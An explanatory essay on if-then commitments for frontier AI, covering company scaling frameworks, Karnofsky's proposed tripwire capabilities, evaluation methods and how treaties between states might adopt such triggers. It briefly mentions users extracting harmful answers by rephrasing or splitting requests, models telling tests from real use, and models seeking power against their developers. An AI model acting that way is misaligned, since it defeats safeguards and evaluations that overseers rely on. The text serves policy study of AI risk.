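# If-then commitments on frontier AI as a basis for agreements between states

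## Background: company safeguards and agreements between states

An if-then commitment is a promise to have specified safeguards in place if an AI model has a specified dangerous capability, and to delay the model's release or further development until they are. For example, if a model can guide a novice in building a weapon of mass destruction, safeguards must prevent users from getting that help and thieves from taking the model. Holden Karnofsky worked through this example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute in Washington. AI companies have made such promises since 2023. Researchers and, later, some governments have considered whether states could make them to one another.

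### The terms of the example

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" for models that can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing text or code and operating a computer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

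Such a model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts these weights, using very large amounts of data, to improve the network's outputs. The finished weights are in effect the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other machines and undo the training that made it refuse dangerous requests, which is why the example has a clause about thieves. Some developers deliberately publish their weights, and nobody can recall such an open-weight model after its release.

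Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in basic arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). For many language models, a common approximation is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers have used such figures as triggers, meaning conditions that bring an obligation into effect. The European Union's AI Act places general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP in a class with "systemic risk", and an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report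 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of the report by Bengio and colleagues.

Compute is attractive as a trigger because it is a physical resource that regulators can measure, and its supply chain is concentrated. However, it is only a proxy for capability. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) point out in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that although more compute has tended to bring more capability, this is an observed pattern rather than a law of nature, and that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

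Developers and governments run evaluations to test whether a model's capabilities are near a trigger. For the weapons example, a cheap evaluation is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology. A much more expensive one is a controlled trial in which novices, half of whom work with the model's help and half without, attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the dangerous ones. A model that fails basic questions is unlikely to be a good adviser, but a pass proves little, because answering questions about biology is not the same as helping a non-expert make a weapon. Even good tests can miss a capability. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter a result considerably, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

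A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model. Developers try to prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and monitoring accounts. To guard against theft of the model's weights, they restrict which employees can access them and harden the systems that store them. Users can sometimes still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into innocuous steps, and one crowd-sourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Developers therefore tend to layer several safeguards, hoping that if one fails, another will work.

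Governments have also begun to test models themselves through AI security institutes. Britain founded the first in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Scholefield and colleagues list similar bodies in the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. These institutes matter for any agreement between states because they can give a government test results that do not come solely from the companies.

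### Company frameworks from 2023

The idea took shape at METR, a non-profit evaluator of AI models, then called ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) outlines what a developer's policy should contain: the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue, the protections needed to contain them, tests that would give early warning, a readiness to pause, and some way for outsiders to check. METR hoped to win over both people who feared AI enough to want a moratorium and those who thought it too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops only where dangerous capabilities appear, so neither group first has to persuade the other about the future. METR acknowledged that the tests might not be accurate enough, and it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It wanted regulation to follow, and in a footnote it listed treaties and conditional sanctions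 among the possible means of international enforcement.

Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, had adopted the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Its Responsible Scaling Policy borrowed from the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its then-current models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself autonomously. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It would secure a level-3 model's weights to a stated standard before training the model, and would deploy the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed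 to get seriously dangerous help from it. Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

Anthropic also had to deal with the risk that a model would overshoot a trigger between two tests. It committed to testing every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (compute adjusted for improvements in training methods). It aimed to set the warning line at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of concern. The effective compute of a model just below that line at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be within the margin. This margin is enough provided that capability rises smoothly with effective compute and the tests reveal everything the model can do.

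OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. OpenAI tracked four kinds of risk (cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy) and scored each as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. It would deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards, and develop further only those that scored high or below. Unlike Anthropic, which attached a list of required measures to each level, OpenAI promised a result and left open how to reach it. Google DeepMind's version came in May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes "Critical Capability Levels" and early-warning tests for them, but the company did not at first specify which safeguards went with which level.

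Company frameworks, as the term is used here, are policies that tie capability levels to safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025. Not all of them are full if-then commitments. METR found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. There was also reason to doubt how well companies would keep promises that nobody enforces. A study cited in *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that they had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly and had done worst on securing model weights.

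From the beginning, these promises also depended on what others did. METR suggested that a developer might continue past its own limits if rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way of preventing those risks, provided it said openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" if, for instance, a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Such a provision, which releases a party if others do not keep to similar terms, is called an escape clause. It is reasonable for a company to want one, since it cannot bind its competitors, let alone a foreign government.

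### Forms of agreement between states

Scholefield and colleagues summarise several reasons that researchers give for favouring international agreements over purely domestic rules. The supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance will probably require states to cooperate. Harm from AI would cross borders. And without an agreement, competition between states could lead them to neglect safety.

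A political declaration is the least demanding form such an agreement can take. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the EU recognised that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI. A declaration needs no ratification and governments can conclude one in weeks, but it creates no legal duty, and the only penalty for ignoring it is some loss of credibility.

Two governments can also reach a bilateral understanding. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. US officials later accused China of breaking this commitment. Such an understanding commits only the two governments, is political rather than legally binding, and lasts as long as both find it useful. But it can be specific, and only two governments have to agree to it, which is a considerable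 advantage if most frontier models come from two countries. Two states can also conclude a legally binding treaty, as Washington and Moscow did several times over nuclear arms.

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds only the states that have joined it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), they must perform it in good faith and cannot use their domestic law to justify a failure to do so. Joining a treaty takes time because signature is usually only the first step. In the United States, ratification requires the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. Treaties may also have escape clauses. A party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and North Korea invoked that clause in 2003.

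A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general duties and establishes regular meetings. The parties add precise obligations later, in protocols. The ozone convention of 1985 did not limit any chemicals, and the parties added limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The United States joined the climate convention of 1992 but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, so Kyoto's emission targets never applied to it. For AI, the most interesting feature is probably the Montreal Protocol's procedure for responding to new science. If consensus fails, the parties can tighten the timetable for chemicals already on its list by a two-thirds vote, and the new timetable binds all of them without fresh ratification. An agreement built on capability triggers would need a similar procedure, since both the tests and the models change within months.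 The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (2024) is a framework convention in name and legal form, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains no capability triggers.

### When the party is a state

A company that promises to pause training controls the run it would have to stop, but a government usually does not and must first give itself the legal power to stop one. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges each party to prohibit private persons on its territory from doing what the state itself has renounced. For AI, California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI undertake to define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities.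 But under both, the companies set these thresholds and tiers themselves. A state that had promised other states to act at a particular trigger would have to impose that trigger on every developer within its borders, including any that had never written a framework.

A state may also develop AI itself, in military or intelligence laboratories that publish nothing. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, and went on to run a very large secret weapons programme that Russia admitted only in 1992. Checking that another state is keeping an agreement is called verification. Capability triggers make it harder in one respect, because a test result showing that a model can break into well-defended networks is itself a military secret. The clause on theft also changes between governments, because the most likely thief may be another party to the agreement.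 Anthropic designed its level-3 security so that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the weights, but it aimed only to make theft expensive for states.

Finally, no court has the authority over states that national courts have over companies. California can seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks its published framework. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states concerned have accepted its jurisdiction, and it depends on the UN Security Council to enforce its judgments. After Nicaragua won its case against the United States in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on pressure from other states, through sanctions, loss of reputation or the threat to stop complying themselves. Within limits, the law of treaties allows other parties to suspend their own obligations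 after a serious breach. This remedy is awkward for an if-then commitment, because if one state built a model without the required safeguards, the others would be free to do the same.

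## The Carnegie papers of 2024: the commitment and six candidate triggers

In 2024 Holden Karnofsky developed a general scheme from what a few companies had begun to do. His *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), published on 13 September, follows a single commitment from the risk that motivates it to the regulation that might one day enforce it. His *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) followed in December and proposes six capabilities that might each deserve such a commitment. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) had used the term "if-then commitments" slightly earlier in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, an article in *Science*, where they asked the major companies to set out their safety measures in advance as a bridge until regulation was complete.

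Karnofsky had close ties to the organisations he was writing about. In 2023 he had worked with METR to define responsible scaling policies and argue for them in public, and he had once sat on OpenAI's board. Both papers disclose that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). According to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile page from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, his work at Anthropic includes designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. He therefore had a stake in companies whose policies he presents as early models, and it is fair to read the papers with that in mind. However, he also wrote that regulators should ultimately be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves.

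### Expert advice on weapons

In the September example, Karnofsky thinks that someone with the right training could make certain chemical or biological weapons on a modest budget, without especially scarce materials, although experts disagree about this for biological weapons. Such a person might also be able to coach a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. Society's main protection is that these experts are few. One estimate given to the US Congress was that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public, and hardly any of them would want to. A model that could take the expert's place would give anyone with access to it such an adviser.

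This reasoning could fail at several points. For example, strict controls on DNA synthesis might stop a novice from obtaining a weapon, however good the advice was. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of the example that some version of the commitment would be worthwhile, and asks how it would work. He does not try to settle how large the risk is.

The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire capability, is the ability to advise a malicious actor interactively, well enough to give the actor a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, he gives the example of an actor with a college education, no deep relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A substantial chance could mean, for instance, more than 10 percent. He does not specify how much damage would count as catastrophic, and mentions Covid-19, with its estimated 7 to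 13 million excess deaths, only as a point of reference.

Small changes to these figures would move the trigger. Karnofsky compares his tripwire with OpenAI's "high" level for such weapons, which concerns a person with basic training in a relevant field, such as an introductory university course in biology. That person needs less help than Karnofsky's graduate, so a model would probably reach OpenAI's level a little earlier. OpenAI's "critical" level is more demanding because the model's help would have to enable anyone at all. Two governments that agreed on wording about "novices" could therefore still disagree about whether a particular model had reached the trigger, unless they also agreed on the novice's education, budget and time.

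If a model has the tripwire capability, the commitment in the Carnegie Endowment paper requires two safeguards. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot provide these safeguards should not deploy or even store the model. Since nobody wants to spend a fortune training a model and then delete it, the storage clause probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

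Karnofsky suggests red teaming to judge whether the safeguard on deployment is good enough. A dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, looks for ways to draw out the dangerous behaviour and certifies the safeguard only if the team finds none. Security for the weights is harder to certify because it depends on many separate practices, and a weakness in one can undermine the rest. For this he points to guidelines from RAND, a US research institute, on the security needed against different kinds of attacker. His example concerns keeping out terrorists, a much lower standard than keeping out a foreign intelligence service. But he describes protection against such services as a major goal of if-then commitments in general, while admitting that no security is likely to be impenetrable to them.

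Openly published weights are a difficult case, because neither safeguard would work once the weights were public. This is an argument for promising never to release the weights of a model that has the tripwire capability. Karnofsky does not go so far as to endorse that promise, because open models have large benefits for research and innovation generally. He thinks some risks could be serious enough to justify tighter protection of a private model but not to justify forgoing an open one. He still expects the framework to improve the debate, since people who disagree about open models in general might agree on which capabilities would make a release irresponsible.

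Karnofsky repeats METR's case for the commitment as a compromise and adds an argument about planning. A company that expects its models to reach the tripwire in a certain number of years can work out when it will need better security and resistance to misuse, and can hire accordingly. Anthropic said its promise had already had this effect on recruitment for several teams. The same argument seems to apply to a government, which would need time to train inspectors and pass laws before a trigger was reached.

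### From an ideal experiment to a set of questions

Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has the tripwire capability. Experimenters would recruit capable people without relevant expertise, give them money, time, basic equipment and the model, and instruct them to make and release a weapon. A control group would get the same resources without the model. If the first group often succeeded and did better than the control group, the model would have the capability.

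Karnofsky lists a series of substitutes, each cheaper and less conclusive than the one before. The closest substitute is a laboratory trial with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that cannot spread between humans but is about as hard to handle as one that can. Such trials were not the main approach in 2024.

A less obvious substitute uses a human expert in place of a future model. Some participants can chat with the expert and others cannot. The comparison shows which steps novices fail at and where advice makes a difference, though it gives no evidence about any particular model. The transcripts can also become quick automated tests. If a participant sent the expert a photograph of an experiment that was going wrong, for instance, testers can later give a model the same photograph and see whether it finds the problem. The comparison also checks the premise of the example, because if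 novices do no better with a real expert's help, there is less reason to fear a model that is only as good as the expert.

The cheapest tests are sets of chemistry and biology questions, but a good score on them is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous. In one intermediate test, Anthropic had people answer harmful biological questions using either its Claude 3 models or internet search alone. People using a version without safeguards were faster and slightly more accurate than those using only internet search, while people using the version with safeguards did no better. Anthropic concluded that the models were below its threshold.

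Tests can understate or overstate what a model can do. A model may look weak because the testers prompted it badly or did not give it suitable tools. The largest Claude 3 model did worse than an older one in some of Anthropic's automated biology tests, and Anthropic took this as a sign that it might not have drawn out everything the model could do. A model may look strong because it memorised similar problems during training. Karnofsky recommends giving skilled researchers enough time to get the best possible performance, and keeping test material off the public web.

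Practical tests are easier than the real task and can miss things, so he allows for a buffer. Safeguards become due when tests suggest that the capability is near, before anyone has shown that it is present. Anthropic's margin of six times the effective compute is an example. OpenAI planned to repeat its tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled, which also limits how far a model can advance unobserved. With a buffer, a developer may pay for safeguards on a model that is still harmless. The right size for the buffer depends mostly on how good the tests are. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made the same point, writing that decisions which rely on a model not having crossed a line need large safety margins, and that better evaluations would allow smaller ones.

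### What makes a good tripwire

By the end of 2024 the companies had published several capability thresholds but had not explained how they arrived at them. Karnofsky did not criticize them for this, since thorough research might have taken years and model development would have continued in the meantime. His December paper proposes five criteria for choosing tripwires and a provisional list of tripwires that might meet them.

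1. The capability is connected to a plausible threat. A model that had it, and that a developer deployed widely without special safeguards, would add to the risks society already faces.
2. Reducing the risk to a low level could require safeguards that are difficult to put in place. If a cheap remedy exists, developers can simply apply it as soon as the risk seems plausible.
3. Without those safeguards, the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
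4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation, the hardest practical test of the capability.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The dollar figures substitute for a comparison of costs and benefits. In principle, safeguards are justified if the expected damage they prevent exceeds their cost, including the benefits people lose when a useful model is delayed or restricted. Expected damage is the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. If, for illustration, "nontrivial" meant 1 percent and "substantial" meant 10 percent, both parts of the criterion would come to an expected loss of $1 billion.

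The damage must also remain high after society has had a chance to react, which rules out many candidates. A model that was very good at fraud might cause some early losses, but banks would improve their detection, partly with the same kind of AI, and might contain the problem before it became catastrophic. An engineered pandemic would allow much less time to learn from early incidents.

Karnofsky mostly considers things that some human experts can already do, to keep the list to capabilities that might come soon. He imagines a model as a remote worker who can write code, make plans and use the internet but has no physical presence, and asks what would follow if anyone could make many copies of this worker. He also leaves out some capabilities because one already on the list would probably give early warning of them.

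His evidence for the individual threats is thin, as he acknowledges. He spoke to staff at the companies and at the US and British AI institutes, and to subject experts, then worked with collaborators from other organisations to make rough estimates of the damage. Researchers had done some exploratory work on most of the threats, but no one had published an in-depth report on any of them. He expected that further analysis might remove some of the tripwires or produce better ones.

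### Limit evaluations

Most evaluations in 2024 set tasks much easier than causing a catastrophe, which was adequate while models did badly on them. Karnofsky was concerned about what testers would do when models began to pass. He defines a limit evaluation as the hardest test of a capability that someone could in principle run within a year or so and use for major decisions. In a limit evaluation of weapons advice, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon.

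A limit evaluation could serve as a last resort if capabilities advanced quickly, but it would be useful even if nobody ran it. Once the designers of cheaper tests know what the limit evaluation requires, they can identify skills a model needs to pass it and test for those. Failure on such a test is evidence that the model lacks the tripwire capability. A written description of the hardest test also leaves less room for argument over phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which appears in OpenAI's framework.

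A model that passed a limit evaluation might still be unable to cause serious harm outside the laboratory, but there would be no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and put the costly safeguards in place. This rule is sensible under uncertainty and would be especially useful between governments, because a state could otherwise keep asking for one more test.

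It is less clear what a model's failure on a test proves. Shortly before the December paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, published a critique titled *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). MIRI accepts that testers can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, since the model can do at least what it does in the test. But it argues that they cannot establish an upper bound, because a different prompt or tool might always reveal more, and that they cannot reliably forecast what future models will be able to do. Making the test harder, as Karnofsky proposes, would still not establish an upper bound.

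The criticism applies to some of the six tripwires more than others. MIRI accepts that evaluations can assess some misuse risks if testers put in enough effort, and advice on weapons seems to be one of these. It considers evaluations much less reliable for risks from AI systems that act autonomously, which matter most for the tripwire on AI research. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI risk research that Karnofsky co-founded, has also concluded that capability evaluations are not on course to do what if-then commitments and similar policies require.

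### The six candidates

Karnofsky's tripwires fall into four areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion, and AI research. For each tripwire, the table lists the damage he thinks possible, the safeguards he suggests and his outline of a limit evaluation.

| Tripwire capability | Possible damage | Safeguards | Limit evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert as well as a human expert could, with a substantial chance of success | Trillions of dollars or more, judging by Covid-19 | Users reliably unable to get the advice; secure storage of the weights | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model |
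| Advanced chemical and biological weapons: raising several moderately resourced state programmes at least to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 | Possibly much more than a natural pandemic | The same, but strong enough to withstand misuse and theft by state programmes | People with the skills of second-tier programme staff attempt safe tasks that normally take top experts |
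| Cyber operations: raising a moderately resourced state programme to the level of the leading intelligence services in remote operations | Hard to estimate; disabled power and water plants, large thefts of secrets | A study of whether attackers or defenders gain more; then, if necessary, very strong protection against misuse and theft | Cyber professionals use the model to attack organisations that have agreed to it |
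| Software vulnerabilities: dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new flaws | Perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year | Similar to those for cyber operations | Vulnerability researchers get early access, and testers see whether their rate of discovery rises |
| Persuasion: dramatically increasing the number of people persuaded per dollar | Hard to quantify; systematic manipulation of elections | An intensive review; then either strong restrictions or permission for everyone | Experts design a campaign around the model and compare it with traditional methods in a randomised trial |
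| AI research and development: doing all the work of a leading company's capability research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speeding up progress compared with 2022–2024 | Speculative; some people invoke human extinction | Security against state espionage; a plan for models that seek power against their developers' wishes; oversight and international coordination | The model attempts tasks from real AI research; developers also watch for acceleration in their models' performance |

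The case is strongest for the two weapons tripwires, because pandemics have already shown how much damage is possible. They were also the first to matter in practice. By mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had both strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that a new model would help a novice make such a weapon.

Karnofsky says the case for both cyber tripwires is probably weaker than for some of the others. For broad cyber operations, he objects that nobody knows how to put a monetary value on the damage. When hackers stole US government employees' personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, the most important harm was arguably to American covert operations in China, which no insurance figure would capture. Damage from attacks that exploit vulnerabilities has been estimated, but the estimates are not obviously large enough. The NotPetya attack of 2017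 cost an estimated $10 billion, which only just reaches the lower of his two amounts. Many years have no attack on that scale, and damage seemed to be trending downward.

Software makers could also use the model to find and patch their own vulnerabilities first, so Karnofsky thinks the danger would come mainly from speed. If attackers had enough valuable exploits, defenders might not issue patches quickly enough, even if they eventually caught up. He therefore first asks for a careful comparison of what attackers and defenders would gain. An agreement would need to leave room for this comparison, because a rule that kept the model from everyone would also keep it from defenders.

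The right safeguard for persuasion is also unclear in advance. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited using their models for political persuasion. If models became very good at it, these rules might give an advantage to people willing to break them or steal the weights. Permitting political persuasion for everyone would remove that advantage but might make it easier to turn wealth into political power. Karnofsky therefore treats the tripwire as a reason to begin an intensive review. His test for the tripwire is more concrete. Researchers already estimate how much television advertising or canvassing costs for each vote it changes, and an experiment could show whether interactive chats with a model cost much less.

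The definitions of two tripwires, for advanced weapons and cyber operations, refer to states. In each, a model would bring a moderately resourced state programme up to the standard of the best. The leading powers may already have such expertise, so the tripwires in effect measure how far it might spread. Karnofsky does not discuss what this means for agreements between states, but the leading powers would probably have a common interest in keeping such models from others, much as the nuclear powers have had in non-proliferation. Other states might well see the same commitment as a way to preserve the leading powers' advantage.

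### AI that does AI research

The tripwire on AI research has the most to do with relations between states. Karnofsky estimated in 2024 that each leading company had at most a few hundred researchers and engineers on its top frontier teams. If a model could do their work at a similar cost, running many copies of it might amount to adding hundreds of thousands of researchers. The copies would improve the next models, which could then do the research even faster. Capabilities relevant to the other five tripwires might arrive in quick succession, before anyone had prepared for them. Researchers would also find it harder to check whether models produced by unfamiliar methods had developed goals of their own.

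Under these conditions, a country with a lead of a few months might soon have vastly more capable models than its rivals. Because they would all know this beforehand, Karnofsky expects extreme pressure to race. Since advanced chips and the machines for making them are scarce, he thinks the competition could even create a danger of violent conflict. Theft would also be unusually attractive, because a state far behind could steal one model, invest heavily in automated research and possibly overtake the country it stole from.

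On this tripwire, Karnofsky writes in the December paper that a framework for regulatory oversight and international coordination could be important for avoiding such outcomes, but he does not elaborate. This tripwire is hard to treat like the others because a developer can improve its own security and test its own models, but it cannot bring about coordination between governments. If coordination were a required safeguard, a company that took its promise literally would have to wait for states to act. A commitment for this tripwire is therefore incomplete unless governments are parties to part of it.

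The definition also has two alternative tests, which require different evidence. The first is whether a model can replace human researchers. Testers can examine this with tasks taken from the researchers' work. Several sets of such tasks existed by 2024, although they could not easily represent projects that take months and need large amounts of compute. The second is whether progress accelerates dramatically in some other way, for instance because AI has skills that complement those of the staff. Developers could look for this in the performance of successive models. Other governments might see some of the acceleration in published results, but they would learn little this way about a laboratory that released nothing.

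### How far the papers go towards states

In the September paper, Karnofsky lays out a possible timeline. For one to two years, more institutions would publish voluntary commitments, including governments as well as companies and civil society groups. He suggests that AI safety institutes could advise on where the tripwires should be. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow. After perhaps two years, once some practices had matured enough for standards, policymakers could write regulations based on the commitments that had proved practical. In 2024 he thought it was too early for the law to prescribe particular commitments.

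Karnofsky expects regulation and "likely even international coordination" to be necessary in the long run, because any given capability becomes cheaper over time, so more actors can produce it and fewer of them will have made commitments. He also mentions that experience with voluntary commitments might eventually inform international policies. He doesn't draft an agreement between states in either paper, or discuss which states would join, what they would owe one another or how they would verify compliance. In the December paper he explicitly sets aside enforcement, transparency and accountability.

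A third article from the same month, Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), helps explain this caution. It compares the companies' early commitments to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a technology company releases to learn from its users. Regulators of nuclear power can estimate the risks of known reactor designs, but nobody can do the same for AI models that do not yet exist, and reaching that standard might take decades. Karnofsky thinks critics who find the commitments vague would do better to ask how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the questions they have listed as open. He concedes that there had been few public revisions.

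Governments cannot do this as easily. A company can replace its policy whenever it likes, whereas every change to legislation means a new political contest, possibly with a different majority. Karnofsky suggests laws that require companies to publish their risk practices and submit to audits but let the companies decide the details. Governments could also set up expert institutes with limited powers and extend those powers later if the institutes earned trust. Revision is a bigger problem for treaties, because a change may need every party's consent unless the text provides for something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments.

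### The escape clause

Incomplete enforcement could make matters worse, because careless developers who break their commitments may take the lead over careful ones who keep them. Karnofsky points out that most ways of reducing AI risk share this problem. For early, voluntary commitments, he suggests an escape clause in which a developer announces that it may stop adhering if another actor that is not adhering is close to building more capable models.

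Karnofsky refers to METR for more detailed language, and METR's version is considerably stricter. A developer that continues must first try every other remedy, be open about the danger, work with governments on immediate limits for all developers, including itself, and accept responsibility for the decision to proceed. Under Karnofsky's short version, a rival's progress is enough to justify continuing, whether or not anyone has tried to stop it.

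That difference would matter a great deal between states. In a close race, each side can usually find reason to believe that the other is about to pull ahead, and intelligence about secret laboratories is rarely good enough to prove otherwise. If a clause depended only on relative capability, a state could easily invoke it in good faith and even more easily abuse it. METR's conditions would at least require a state to make its case and seek a common limit before it left.

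Poor security for model weights could also help release a developer from its promise, because someone who steals the developer's model and runs it with few precautions becomes exactly the kind of competitor the clause is about. In 2024 Karnofsky hoped that no one would need the clause soon, because the most capable models of the next generation seemed likely to come from a small number of developers who had shown interest in such commitments. Over time, he wanted wide consensus and strong enforcement.

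### Limits and early reception

Karnofsky describes work on if-then commitments as "experimenting and prototyping" and warns that many of the tests of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. He also cautions against assuming that the commitments would be ready to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrived in the next few years. He notes that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability, so the framework may not be cautious enough for people who think the danger is both huge and imminent.

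Karnofsky also thinks the approach suits only some risks. It works best where prevention is feasible and important, as with a few distinct catastrophes. Harm that builds up through many small incidents may be too hard to define in advance, and responding to it as it appears may be better. The most serious risk could also be one that nobody has thought of. His partial answer is that the same safeguards help against many threats. Strong protection for a model's weights, for example, would probably be useful whatever a thief wanted to do with them.

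Scholars with different priorities proposed a similar idea. On 24 September 2024, eleven days after Karnofsky's first paper, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) called for more research before governments adopted far-reaching rules, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wrote during a dispute over Senate Bill 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed a few days later. The seventeen signatories included the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Percy Liang and Dawn Song, who had also signed the article in *Science*. They wanted a high standard of evidence for any policy that was hard to reverse, and objected that no solid evidence supported the compute thresholds in American and European rules.

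Yet rather than simply wait, they proposed a blueprint that would match conditions that may arise in society to candidate policy responses. Researchers would first classify the risks and study how much AI adds to each one, compared with existing tools such as search engines. They would then classify the possible policies and match them to conditions. The signatories hoped that people who disagreed about how likely a large cyberattack was could still agree on what to do if the evidence changed. Fiscal, climate and disaster policy already use similar arrangements.

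The statement does not mention Karnofsky. An important difference is that for Bommasani and colleagues a condition could be either a specific capability or a specific demonstrated harm, while Karnofsky uses only capabilities because he wants safeguards in place before the harm occurs. A demonstrated harm is much better evidence and would be easier for governments to agree on, but safeguards triggered by an engineered pandemic would come far too late.

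A commentator in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noticed the resemblance and argued that if-then commitments are evidence-based, since no restriction applies until a test shows that it should. Until then, companies would have to do little more than make a plan and test their models regularly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise argues that, apart from the expense of designing and running the tests, the commitments need not slow AI development until the conditions are met. This is slightly too optimistic if there is a buffer, or if security takes years to build, because companies must then spend some of the money before the trigger is met. By 2026 the idea had become a standard part of the field. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments a key part of company frameworks, and they too use the example of AI helping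 novices with weapons.

People disagreed more about who should write and enforce the commitments. According to the Transformer commentator, some wanted them to remain voluntary, some wanted governments to make companies write and keep their own, and some wanted governments to write them as well. The commentator preferred the second option, arguing that too little was known about dangerous capabilities to put particular tripwires into law, but that if legislators waited until a model had crossed one, a law might take another two years. The commentator also inferred from reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests that companies under competitive pressure would ignore unenforced promises.

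## What companies did when their own triggers were reached

The companies' record is so far the only real test of if-then commitments. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both built models that came close enough to a serious trigger that the companies acted on their promises. Anthropic did so in May 2025 over a trigger for biological weapons, and OpenAI did so in August 2026 over one for cyberattacks.

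### What the frameworks now require

Most companies chose capabilities as their triggers because the alternatives were worse. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, explains the choice. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records of how aircraft fail, but nobody has such records for AI. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Capability thresholds are a compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds, although they leave out how people will use a model after its release.

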